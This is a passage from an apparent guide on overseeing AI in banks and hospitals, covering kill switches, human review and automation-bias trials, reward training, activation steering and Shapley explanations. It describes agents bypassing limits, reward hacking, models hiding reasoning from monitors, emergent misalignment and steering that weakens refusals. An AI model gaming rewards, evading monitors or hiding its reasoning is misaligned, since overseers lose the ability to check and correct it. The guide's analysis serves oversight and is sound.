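A kill switch for a chatbot can simply cut the connection to the model. For an agent, the bank must also revoke its access to other systems and cancel its queued actions, or a payment it has already scheduled may still go out. An automatic monitor can respond faster than a person. OpenAI describes one that reviews an agent's whole sequence of actions for signs that the agent is bypassing a limit, and can pause the session and alert the user. Such a monitor can miss things, so staff still need a switch they can operate themselves. Speed will matter more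 as agents work alone for longer. Tolomia notes that JPMorgan Chase planned to deploy agents in 2026 that could run for hours without human intervention.

A backlog builds quickly while the model is off. If a bank receives 400 applications a day and its staff can assess 150 by hand, 3,750 applications will be waiting after three working weeks, which is five weeks' work for the staff. New applicants would then wait longer than the 30 days Regulation B allows. The bank therefore needs spare staff, a simpler scorecard for clear cases, or a plan to accept fewer applications. It should also have staff assess some files by hand while the model is running, so that they don't lose the skill.

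### Approving each output or monitoring the flow

A person who approves each output can prevent harm to the individual concerned, but the work grows with the number of files. Reviewing 1,000 files at six minutes each takes 100 hours. Monitoring takes much less work, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cautions that it detects harm to individuals late. If 30 of the 1,000 files contain errors, a monitor who samples 50 files would find only one or two of the 30 on average.

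Monitoring is better than case-by-case review for finding patterns. An officer who approves refusals one at a time may never notice that they are concentrated among applicants from one district. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) combines the two approaches in a lending example, where a loan officer or risk manager makes every final decision and can pause the system if bias appears.

Some firms may prefer to have people review only the cases where the model is uncertain. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) identifies a risk in this design. If a model rates an applicant as a good risk but flags its prediction as uncertain, the flag may prompt the lender to refuse. If lenders do this more often to members of one group, that group can end up worse off than if the model had decided alone. A bank that uses such flags should compare approval rates between groups both before and after human review.

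### Trials with wrong advice

Review protects people only if reviewers notice wrong outputs. Researchers have tested this by giving professionals advice that they know to be wrong.

In a randomised trial in Pakistan from June to August 2025, 44 physicians each diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*. Half the physicians received accurate recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports average scores for diagnostic reasoning of 84.9% with accurate advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. The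 physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively.

These averages include the three cases where both groups received accurate advice, so the damage in the other three was probably about twice the average. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations lowered accuracy below the unaided level.

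Cusacovich and colleagues had thirteen Spanish family doctors hold 260 simulated consultations by voice, with each case randomly assigned to AI help or none. Doctors included a correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with the tool and 62.3% without it. When the tool's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who saw it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time. Doctors who couldn't see it did so 38.8% of the time, presumably because the same symptoms misled them. The difference of 17 percentage points could be due to chance (p = 0.09), and one of the researchers works for the tool's vendor. Still, because unaided doctors made some of the same mistakes, a hospital that blamed every shared mistake on the AI would exaggerate automation bias.

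Doctors may be even less likely to catch errors in routine correspondence. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a non-randomised 2025 simulation in which 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 AI drafts of replies to patients, four of which contained errors. On average, the physicians missed two-thirds of the flawed drafts, and only one dealt with all four. Yet 90% considered the drafts trustworthy. More careful checking may cancel out the time saved by having a draft. Researchers quoted in Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) analysed 146,000 conversations with patients and concluded that physicians may spend longer editing AI replies than writing their own.

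The largest experiment studied discrimination, using statistical models instead of language models. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Germany and Italy to choose between pairs of applicants for loans or jobs. Some had no AI, some had one that ignored gender and nationality, and some had one that used both. The researchers told participants which kind they had and showed them how each characteristic affected the recommendation. Participants were equally likely to follow either AI. In later interviews and workshops, they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. A bank therefore can't assume that its loan officers will correct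 a discriminatory model, even if it warns them.

Worledge and colleagues had more encouraging results. They randomly assigned 66 law students to review debt cases with or without their tool, giving 204 case reviews in each group. Students with the tool were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and took 25.9% less time per requirement. They followed some of the tool's wrong recommendations but caught most of them. The tool's checked quotations probably helped, because a student can confirm a payment date on a cited page much faster than by searching the whole file. A doctor can't confirm a diagnosis so easily, but the studies differ in too many other ways to show that the quotations explain the better results.

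Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an earlier experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

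Nobody has yet established which warnings would help most. A registered trial from Lahore University of Management Sciences, *Mitigating automation bias in physician LLM diagnostic reasoning using behavioral nudges*, will test colour-coded signals that show physicians how confident to be in each recommendation. The registry lists it as not yet enrolling.

### How many errors get past reviewers

Suppose a model processes 1,000 files and makes an error in 30 of them (3%). If reviewers catch 60% of the errors, they correct 18 and leave 12, so the final error rate is 1.2%. If they catch one-third, as in the study of patient messages, 20 errors remain.

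This calculation assumes that reviewers never spoil a correct output. A fuller version is

errors left = N × e × (1 − c) + N × (1 − e) × w

where N is the number of files, e the model's error rate, c the catch rate, and w the share of correct outputs that reviewers wrongly change. If w is 1%, reviewers add about 10 errors to the 12 they missed. If w is 2%, they add about 19, and the total of 31 is slightly more than the model made by itself. A bank that counts overrides as proof of careful review could miss this completely.

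Time pressure can change both how many errors reviewers miss and how serious those errors are. If rushing cut the catch rate from 60% to 40%, reviewers would miss 18 of 30 errors instead of 12. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI. In about 7% of cases, wrong advice led an expert to abandon a correct estimate. A time limit didn't make this more frequent, but it made the resulting estimates less accurate. The experts used an image model, so a hospital should test whether the same happens with written summaries.

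Real reviewers often have less time than participants in trials. Worledge and colleagues estimate that attorneys at the Los Angeles court spend about four minutes on a case, and the files in their sample averaged 55 pages. The court granted all 92 requests for default judgment in a random sample, although six had defects that should have prevented it. Students without AI, who had up to ten minutes and a checklist, rejected 73% of cases with defects that serious. The effects of the extra time and the checklist can't be separated in this study, but either would be an inexpensive way to improve human review.

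A firm can't tell from the number of corrections alone what share of the model's errors its reviewers catch. If they correct 18 files, the model may have made 18 errors or 60. The firm can estimate the share by planting known errors among ordinary files without telling reviewers which files contain them. If it plants 50 and reviewers catch 30, the estimated catch rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 46% to 72%. At those rates, reviewers would miss about 8 to 16 errors in a batch that contained 30.

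The planted errors should resemble the model's real ones, and someone must remove them before any decision reaches a customer or patient. They should also be rare. In the trials above, between a fifth and a half of the cases contained planted errors, which may have kept participants more alert than an officer who has just read 40 correct files in a row. One planted error in every 50 files would be closer to normal conditions, though the firm would need 2,500 files to plant 50 errors.

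Planted errors also train reviewers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that reviewers practise on cases they later learn were wrong, and that overriding the system not harm anyone's career. Protecting careers matters if a bank judges its officers by how many files they finish, because an officer who investigates the system's doubtful recommendation will finish fewer.

### Ben Green's case against oversight rules

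Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policy documents and argued that most evidence contradicts their main assumption, that people can reliably oversee algorithms. People accept bad recommendations and override good ones. In several US jurisdictions, judges often detained defendants despite a recommendation for release based on their risk score, and some treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Explanations can also increase people's trust in wrong recommendations.

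Green's deeper objection is that oversight rules can legitimise flawed systems. Officials who would hesitate to let a poor algorithm make decisions alone may adopt it if a person has to sign off, and that person then takes the blame for its mistakes. He therefore criticises State v. Loomis, which allowed judges to consider a risk score in sentencing but not to let it determine the sentence. Green argues that a score can improve sentencing only if it influences the sentence, so it is useless if judges may use it only to support a sentence they would have given anyway.

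He doesn't propose removing people from oversight. He wants an agency to justify in writing why it needs an algorithm and to provide evidence that its form of oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the plan before the agency could use the algorithm.

The best reply to Green accepts his demand for evidence but disputes how discouraging the evidence is. Much of his evidence concerns risk scores, which give a reviewer little to check. Students using Worledge and colleagues' tool, which gives them something to check, were more accurate than the tool alone on six of seven requirements, although the differences were small and not statistically significant. Some people also have knowledge that an algorithm lacks. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges, describes a study of 62 judges in which some outperformed the algorithm's recommendations, perhaps because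 they were better at picking out relevant information. Oversight can also serve purposes besides accuracy. *Better together* connects it with accountability and empathy, and a patient whose insurer refuses to cover treatment may reasonably want to put their case to someone who can change the decision.

One view is that lawmakers should keep human review but require proof that it works. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires systems that people can oversee effectively, but it sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* argued for mandatory testing while the law was still a proposal. Waiting for a lawsuit is a poor alternative because expert testimony is for now the only workable way to prove that automation bias occurred, according to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025).

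Testing answers Green's point about false security better than his point about blame. In a guide, Spain's data protection authority, AEPD (2025), calls it a mistake to assume that reviewers have the authority to decide and suitable means of overriding the system. If a bank allows two minutes per file and its own tests show that officers miss most errors at that speed, the manager who set the target is more responsible for the missed errors than the officer who signed.

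## Control by reinforcement learning and steering

Filters, permissions and reviewers leave the model unchanged, but a firm with enough access can also change the model itself, by training it further with rewards (reinforcement learning) or by altering its activations while it runs (steering). Both methods shift the probabilities of different answers, so neither can guarantee a result the way a cap on payments does. They are still attractive because they may influence qualities that no exact rule captures, such as caution or even-handedness.

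### How rewards change a model

In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers, a person or program scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) begins with people comparing pairs of answers. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r that predicts their choices. Under the usual formula, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

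1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

If a reward model scores answer A at 2 and answer B at 1, people should prefer A about 73% of the time. A reward model lets developers train for qualities that are hard to define, such as tone, but it also learns the weaknesses of the judges whose preferences it was trained on, such as a liking for polished answers.

A program assigns checkable rewards. It might give a point if the answer to a sum is correct, or if every interest rate in a chatbot's reply appears on the bank's price list. The program applies the same rule every time, but someone must be able to write it.

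With either kind of score, training usually tries to make this quantity as large as possible:

expected r(x, y) − β × KL(π, π₀)

Here x is the question, y the answer, π the model in training and π₀ the starting model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities have drifted from where they started. It is the average of ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the answers the trained model gives. The number β sets the price of drifting. For a single question, the best possible probabilities are

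π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes them add up to 1.

Suppose a bank wants its chatbot to stop recommending investments. The bank writes a program that gives 1 point to any answer containing the words "this is not financial advice" and 0 to any other. A customer asks whether to move their savings into the bank's own fund, and the chatbot has three possible answers.

| Answer | Reward | Before training | After, β = 0.5 | After, β = 0.1 |
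|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains the fund's fees and risks, with the disclaimer | 1 | 30% | 62.3% | 75.0% |
| Recommends the fund, with the disclaimer | 1 | 10% | 20.8% | 25.0% |
| Recommends the fund, without the disclaimer | 0 | 60% | 16.9% | 0.007% |

At β = 0.5, the average reward rises from 0.40 to 0.83, and the penalty stops it from rising further. A model that always gave the top answer would get a reward of 1, but subtracting the penalty of 0.5 × ln(1/0.3) = 0.60 would leave 0.40, no better than the untrained model.

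### Satisfying the reward but missing the duty

At β = 0.1, the bank's program would score almost every answer as compliant, but a quarter of customers would still receive a recommendation, down from 70% before training. Recommendations with a disclaimer would become two and a half times as common, because the program can't distinguish them from compliant answers. The penalty for drifting from the original model doesn't prevent this, because the two rewarded answers keep their original ratio of three compliant answers to one recommendation with a disclaimer.

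A model can earn full reward without doing the task well, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, if a law firm rewards a model for citing only real cases, a memo can earn full marks while leaving out the one decision that binds the court. Penalising a model for what it writes in its visible reasoning is also risky, because the model may learn to leave things out of that reasoning.

The bank could replace its program with a second model that judges whether an answer amounts to a recommendation. That would close this gap, but training would then favour any answers that the judge wrongly approves. The bank therefore needs a final test that is not used in training, such as having compliance staff read a random sample of answers.

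Even a perfect reward leaves some risk. The probability of the unrewarded answer in the table falls only to 0.007%, so about 70 of every million customers asking this question would still receive it.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Training can also change behaviour that nobody meant to change. The clearest evidence comes from fine-tuning on example answers, which adjusts the weights without using a reward. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on wrong answers to questions in a single field, such as health, law or personal finance. The model became broadly misaligned and also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. Subtly wrong training answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. This is a problem for a bank that wants to train a model on its old customer letters, because its staff are less likely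 to remove subtle errors than obvious ones.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%.

Mixing normal conversation into the training data seems to protect against broad misalignment. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained six small models on data that was half bad medical, financial or sports advice and half normal conversation. Five of the six showed negligible broad misalignment. The sixth, a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, still gave misaligned answers 18% of the time (±8 percentage points).

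These researchers deliberately chose harmful data, and few firms would train on anything as bad. Still, given their results, a firm could reasonably take the precautions of mixing ordinary conversations into the training data and testing the trained model on subjects the training didn't cover.

### Adding a direction to the activations

Steering changes the activations and leaves the weights alone. In the simplest method, a researcher collects texts that show the desired behaviour and texts that don't, records the model's activations on both, and subtracts one average from the other:

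w = average(with the behaviour) − average(without it)

While the model runs, a program adds a multiple of this direction to the activations at a chosen layer:

x′ = x + αw

The number α sets the strength, and a negative value pushes the other way.

The toy customer-service system described earlier had two activations, 1.0 and 0.5. Suppose its activations average (0.5, 1.5) on cautious replies and (1.5, 0.5) on incautious ones, so w is (−1, 1). With α at 0.5, the activations become (0.5, 1.0). The option "look up the order", whose learned numbers are 2.0 and 1.0, now scores 2.0 instead of 2.5. The other options' scores also change according to their own learned numbers. In a real model, the change usually happens at a middle layer and every later layer transforms it, so nobody can work out the final effect by hand.

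*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists three advantages of steering: it usually needs less data than fine-tuning, it takes little compute to run, and a firm can switch it off by setting the steering strength α to zero, which restores the original model exactly.

The steering direction can also come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature, so a program can steer a model towards a concept such as "refusal" without anyone collecting example texts. This seems ideal for a regulated firm because it would provide a labelled control for each concept.

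### How steering compares with a written instruction

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested whether such steering works in *AxBench*. They took 500 concepts from a public list of sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature labels and tried to make two Google models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, include each concept in their answers to ordinary requests. Another language model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the request and reading fluently. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer that scored zero on any of them scored zero overall.

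| Method | Average score (out of 2) |
|---|---|
| Written instruction | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights (LoRA) | 0.615 |
| A direction trained on examples (ReFT-r1) | 0.543 |
| The difference between two averages | 0.239 |
| An SAE feature | 0.165 |

Prompting the model worked best. Increasing the steering strength was not a solution because it made every steering method worse at following the user's request.

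Wu and colleagues acknowledge that bad labels caused part of the SAE's poor result. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) labelled features by matching them with users' tags on Stack Exchange posts. With these labels, SAE steering of the 9B model came close to the LoRA score in *AxBench* but remained below written instructions. They still describe steering as "controlled damage" to the model and consider it less useful in production than in research.

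*AxBench* tested tasks such as mentioning baseball in a poem, whereas most regulated firms need models to meet legal duties. The answers were also at most 128 tokens long, too short to show whether an instruction loses its effect over a long conversation. The results still support the view that a firm should try a written instruction before it pays for steering, and should adopt steering only if it does better on the firm's own test.

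### Side effects of steering

Steering works better for some behaviours and inputs than for others. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) found that it tends to work better when the two sets of example activations are clearly separated. A firm could check this separation with little effort before running a larger test.

Steering often causes unintended changes. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affected the others in three open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The effects were often asymmetric. For example, steering behaviour A could strengthen behaviour B, while steering B weakened A. The researchers could forecast many of these effects before steering, which would help a firm decide what to retest.

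Steering a model toward a harmless goal can make it less safe. According to *Steering Externalities* (2026), steering a model to be more compliant or to write in JSON, a standard data format, weakened its refusals and made it substantially easier to manipulate into answering harmful requests. A bank that needs output in a fixed format should probably use constrained decoding, which doesn't change the activations. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that steering can also cause the kind of broad misalignment seen after training on a narrow task.

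Researchers have begun to reduce the harm that steering can do to a model's safety behaviour. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) describes a method that learns which part of a steering direction causes this harm and removes it, while keeping most of the intended effect. A firm would still have to test the repaired version, since the repair also changes the model.

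### Choosing a feature for every token

A fixed steering direction pushes the model the same way at every token, even where this doesn't help. Cho and colleagues designed Control Reinforcement Learning (CRL) to choose a different sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature for each token. The language model and the SAE stay frozen, and reinforcement learning trains only a small controller.

1. It reads the state, which is the list of activations at one chosen layer.
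2. The controller, a network with two layers, gives a score to each of about 16,000 SAE features. A mask limits the choice to a small starting set plus any features that have already been active in the answer.
3. The controller picks the feature with the highest score. (During training it draws at random according to the scores, so that it tries alternatives.)
4. The program adds that feature's direction to the activations, x′ = x + c × d(i), where d(i) is the direction of feature i. The strength c is the same for every token, and the researchers set it from training examples that the model got right.
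5. The model finishes its calculation and produces the token, and the log records which feature the controller chose.

The reward comes at the end. In multiple-choice and mathematics tests, it is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In tests with harmful requests, it is 1 if a separate classifier judges that the model refused.

A second small network, the critic, estimates the expected reward from the current activations. If the estimate is 0.4 and the answer receives a reward of 1, the difference of +0.6 makes the controller's choices more likely. If the answer receives 0, the difference of −0.4 makes them less likely. The training algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), removes the incentive to change the probability of a choice by more than 20% in one update.

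The controller adds 8–9% to the running time. Each task needs its own controller, and training one for the 2B model takes between 37 minutes and five and a half hours on one data-centre graphics processor, depending on the task.

### What the learned choices added

With CRL, Gemma 2 2B refused 49.12% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, up from 41.46%. This gain seems less worthwhile when compared with the results of much simpler ways of picking a feature.

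| How the program chose the feature | HarmBench refusals |
|---|---|
| No steering | 41.46% |
| At random | 45.35% |
| At random, with CRL's mask | 46.96% |
| The most active feature | 48.03% |
| CRL without the mask | 48.67% |
| CRL | 49.12% |

Amplifying a random feature produced half of CRL's 7.66-point gain, and amplifying the most active feature produced 86% of it. Learning which feature to amplify added only 1.09 points more, which is less than the standard deviation of CRL's score over three runs (1.59 points). The unsteered score had a standard deviation of 9.05 points, so the full gain is also uncertain.

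The same classifier supplied the reward during training and scored the final test, so the controller may have learned partly to produce text that the classifier labels as a refusal. Cho and colleagues acknowledge the problem and argue that random steering, which was never trained against the classifier, gained far less. Their argument has some merit, but steering the most active feature also involved no training against the classifier and came within about a point of CRL.

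On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, CRL raised accuracy from 52.06% to 55.37%. Most of the gain came from correcting the answer format, because the unsteered model sometimes replied with an asterisk or a blank instead of a letter. In a separate single run, constrained decoding alone raised accuracy from 51.5% to 55.19%, and CRL reached 55.55%. The learned features added only 0.36 points, or about one question in 280, and with a single run this difference could be due to chance.

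CRL did better on ambiguous questions from BBQ, a test of social bias in which the right answer is often that the text doesn't give enough information. It raised the score from 60.17% to 65.86%, while choosing features at random or picking the most active ones slightly lowered it. The improvement is the best evidence that the controller learned something useful, and it is relevant to lenders with a duty not to discriminate. But the result varied by about three points between runs, and multiple-choice questions about stereotypes are very different from loan files.

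Two further results limit what a firm could conclude about safety. With the larger LLaMA 3.1 8B, steering raised the refusal rate on HarmBench from 0.71% to 6.07%, so the model still failed to refuse about 94% of the harmful requests. The MMLU controller also lowered accuracy on school mathematics by 10.31 points.

Steering several layers at once had a much stronger effect, and the model refused 87.14% of HarmBench requests. The paper's results tables don't include this figure, so its stability is hard to judge. Steering several layers also loses the method's main attraction, which is that an investigator can point to a single change per token when the program changes one feature at one layer. When the program changes a feature at many layers, the changes interact, and it is hard to tell which one mattered. Cho and colleagues present the 38-point gap as a tradeoff for clear attribution.

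A bank that only wanted more refusals would probably choose the version with many layers, or add a filter instead of changing the activations. The single-layer version is more useful as a research tool, which is how Cho and colleagues mainly present it.

### When the controller learns to polish its style

Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, also trained a small network to steer SAE features. The network can turn many features up or down at each token, an average of 58 in the 9B Gemma model. It is trained on pairs of answers in which one is preferred, using SimPO, which needs no separate reward model and has no KL penalty. The table compares this approach with using SimPO to train all the model's weights.

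| Gemma 2 9B | Starting model | All weights trained | Feature steering | Steering without style features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error on the preference task (lower is better) | 6.09 | 2.74 | 2.46 | 2.62 |
| Truthfulness test | 61.02% | 59.4% | 62.08% | 62.80% |
| School mathematics | 75.73% | 77.78% | 0.00% | 18.57% |
| Open-ended answers a judge preferred to a reference | 34.71% | not given | 0.20% | 5.57% |

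Feature steering did best on the goal it was trained for but left the model almost useless. A firm that checked only the preference error, or even the truthfulness test, would have approved the method.

Because every adjustment acted on a labelled feature, Ferrao and colleagues could investigate what had gone wrong. The share of active features related to style and formatting rose by 256%, while the share related to matters such as honesty and safety fell by 54%. Switching off the steering of style features raised the preference error far more per feature than switching off the steering of honesty and safety features. They call this "style-hacking", because the network had learned to improve the presentation of answers instead of their substance. The labels came from an automatic classifier that agreed only moderately with people, so the direction of these changes is more reliable than the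 exact percentages.

Ferrao and colleagues suspect that the missing KL penalty let the network push style features to extremes. Its absence can't be the whole explanation, because training all the weights of the 9B model without a KL penalty left its mathematical ability intact, although the 2B model's mathematical ability collapsed under both methods. Retraining without the style features recovered only a small part of the lost ability.

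The study suggests that a bank could use feature steering without deploying it to customers. A validator could train a feature-steering network on the bank's own preference data to find out what the data rewards. If it rewards bullet points and confident phrasing, the bank can correct the data before training the model it plans to deploy.

### Tests in finance and medicine

Steering has performed better in some financial experiments. Park, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Your AI, On a Dial*, gave five open-weight models equal amounts of good and bad news about 427 companies and made them choose between buying and selling. They measured bias as

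(buy decisions − sell decisions) / (buy decisions + sell decisions)

so a score of 0 means equal numbers of each. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B scored +0.575, which means it chose to buy about 79% of the time. Adding a constant to a single neuron brought the score to −0.010. Llama-4-Scout, which has 109 billion parameters, went from +0.623 to −0.026. Across seven benchmarks, no model's score changed by more than 1.6 points.

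Park and colleagues also compared the neuron with a written instruction, matching the two so that both made Qwen3-8B equally pessimistic in a short text. As they lengthened the text from about 550 to 16,000 tokens, the instruction's effect faded while the neuron's held steady. Steering may therefore be useful to firms that analyse long documents, an advantage that the short answers in *AxBench* would not reveal.

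The steering setting does not transfer between tasks. The neutral setting for Qwen3-8B was −11.44 when the model received the evidence directly and −34.42 when it searched for evidence itself. In the search task, the steered model's queries also put 88% more emphasis on bad news. A bank that adjusted the setting would therefore change the research behind a recommendation as well as the recommendation itself.

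Balanced totals also don't make each decision right. Steering Qwen3-8B to neutrality changed 29.6% of its decisions, including those on JPMorgan Chase and NVIDIA, which both went from buy to sell although the evidence hadn't changed. A broker still needs a reasonable basis for each recommendation, and a neuron's setting doesn't provide one.

Chen, Didisheim and colleagues (2025), in *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM*, steered Gemma 2 9B with an SAE feature for risk aversion. They offered the model two equally risky projects, one of them more valuable, so even a very cautious investor should choose that one. The steered model always chose the more valuable project, but when they instead used written instructions to make the model increasingly risk-averse, it eventually chose the other.

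They also found that instructions changed many unrelated features while steering changed few. That comparison is somewhat biased towards steering because the steering method and the measure use the same SAE. The choice between projects is stronger evidence because anyone can see which answer is wrong.

Their attempt to correct a forecast is harder to generalise. The model had wrongly predicted that the interest rate on US Treasury bills would rise during the 2008 financial crisis. Amplifying a feature related to central-bank policy made it predict a fall. The researchers chose that feature already knowing the right answer, which a bank forecasting next year's rates would not have.

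The medical evidence is less developed. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) steered a radiology model with 67 features picked to find the best case, so its results don't show how a typical feature behaves. *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors* (2026) targets particular types of clinical error in what it calls the first use of SAE steering for writing medical reports. *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (2026) sets a good standard by reporting the effect of random directions beside every result. The same comparison made CRL's gain on HarmBench look small.

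Hospitals may find SAE features more useful in training. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) uses them to reduce a patient-risk model's reliance on documentation quirks with no clinical meaning. None of these studies tested legal work, where a steered model's citations would need as much checking as any other model's.

### How far these methods provide control

The four properties of control give different verdicts on training and steering.

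| Property | Training with rewards | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Staying within limits | Makes breaches rarer but not impossible | The same, and it may weaken refusals |
| Behaving consistently | Can concentrate probability on the rewarded answers | Can outlast a written instruction in long texts, but its effect varies between inputs |
| Changing on purpose without side effects | Can alter unrelated behaviour | Also has side effects, though a firm can adjust the strength or remove the change at once |
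| Stopping | Requires an outside control | Requires an outside control |

Steering is better than training when a firm may need to reverse a change quickly, because undoing training requires reinstalling an earlier version of the model, which the firm must have kept. Neither method is a safe way to stop an agent, because a model that is more inclined to halt may still continue.

Steering can also repair some of the damage done by training. After training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data, researchers steered it towards honesty. Its score on an honesty test rose above its original level, but it still gave misaligned answers more than 20% of the time. A firm with a model like this should go back to the version from before the training on risky data.

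### Who can use them when the weights are closed

Steering requires access to a model's activations, and the vendors of the leading closed models don't normally give customers that access. A bank that can only exchange text with such a model can't add a direction, amplify a feature or test the effect of either. It may be able to buy further training as a service, but the vendor decides which kinds of training to offer and keeps the resulting weights.

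A bank can steer an open-weight model that it runs itself, but SAE steering also requires a good SAE for that exact model, which is expensive to make. CRL relied on published SAEs for Gemma and LLaMA, and Cho and colleagues note that there are no public SAEs for closed frontier models. Park and colleagues avoided the need for an SAE by using a single neuron, but they warn that any change to the weights or the serving software may require finding the setting again.

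The bank may therefore have to use a weaker open model instead of a stronger closed one if it wants steering. For most uses, the evidence doesn't justify giving up much ability to get it, because written instructions and outside controls work on both kinds of model. An open model has other advantages for a regulated firm, such as a version that never changes without notice.

Vendors could offer steering as a setting in their services. A customer should then ask for the steering strength in use, a record of every change to it, and the results of tests for side effects. If the vendor changed the setting without notice, the customer would face the same problem as with an unannounced model update.

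### What a log of interventions explains

An investigator can see from CRL's log exactly what the controller did, for example that it amplified feature 7708 at token 12, at layer 21. If the bank also stores the model version, the input and the steering strength, it can rerun the answer with the steering on and off. Cho and colleagues also look for branch points, where two runs have the same text up to a token and then diverge because the controller amplified different features. Comparisons like these can show that an intervention changed the result.

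A feature's label doesn't reliably explain why steering it changes an answer. In the mathematics test, a feature labelled "mathematical expressions or equations" was associated with one answer that became correct and ten that became wrong. A feature for the word "vice" was associated with 11 corrections and four new errors. In another case, amplifying a feature labelled "emotional relationships" led the model to the correct formula for calculating speed. Someone who read the labels as the model's reasons would get a plausible explanation with little connection to the result.

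*What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) examined steering towards and away from refusal. A model's attention mechanism determines which earlier tokens to draw on and what information to take from them. Steering mostly affected the information taken, and it lost only 8.83% of its effect when Cheng and colleagues froze the choice of tokens. This helps explain how steering works, but not why an unsteered model would refuse a particular request.

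If a bank steers its lending model towards caution and the model recommends refusing an applicant, the bank can rerun the application without steering. If the model still recommends refusal, the steering log doesn't explain the decision, because the model would have recommended refusal anyway. If the model now recommends approval, the steering changed the result, and a validator would want to know how many other applicants it affected.

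Neither result gives the applicant the reasons that Regulation B requires, because "we amplified feature 7708" is a fact about the bank's system. To find those reasons, the bank has to keep the steering at its normal setting and change the facts in the application.

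## Explanations from inputs and from the model's own words

A bank that wants to know the reasons for a refusal can change facts in the application and measure how the result changes. It can also read the reasons the model writes, which takes very little work. Changing the facts gives better evidence but requires running the model many times. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that in 2024 the Monetary Authority of Singapore found a general lack of established methods for explaining the outputs of generative AI. A firm therefore has to justify whichever method it picks.

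### Shapley values

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, divides the change in a prediction model's output among the facts about an applicant. It adapts a method the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for fairly dividing a group's winnings among its members. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, a 2024 survey of British financial firms found that SHAP was among the explanation methods the firms used most.

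Suppose a model gives an applicant a 20% chance of approval. She has a low income, has missed payments and has recently moved. The bank compares her with a reference applicant, such as a typical approved customer, to whom the model gives 90%. The bank then creates applications that combine facts from both people and runs the model on each.

| Facts taken from the applicant | Chance of approval |
|---|---|
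| None | 90% |
| Income | 60% |
| Missed payments | 70% |
| Recent move | 85% |
| Income and missed payments | 25% |
| Income and recent move | 55% |
| Missed payments and recent move | 65% |
| All three | 20% |

The Shapley value of fact i is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of facts, S is a set of the applicant's facts that leaves out i, and |S| is the size of that set. The sum runs over every such set. v(S) is the chance of approval when the facts in S come from the applicant and the rest from the reference. The formula averages the effect of adding fact i over every order in which the bank could add the facts.

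With three facts, the weights are 1/3 for adding a fact first, 1/6 for adding it after each of the other two, and 1/3 for adding it last. Income therefore scores

(−30 × 1/3) + (−45 × 1/6) + (−30 × 1/6) + (−45 × 1/3) = −37.5

The same method gives −27.5 for the missed payments and −5 for the move. The three values add up to −70, the whole gap between the two applicants.

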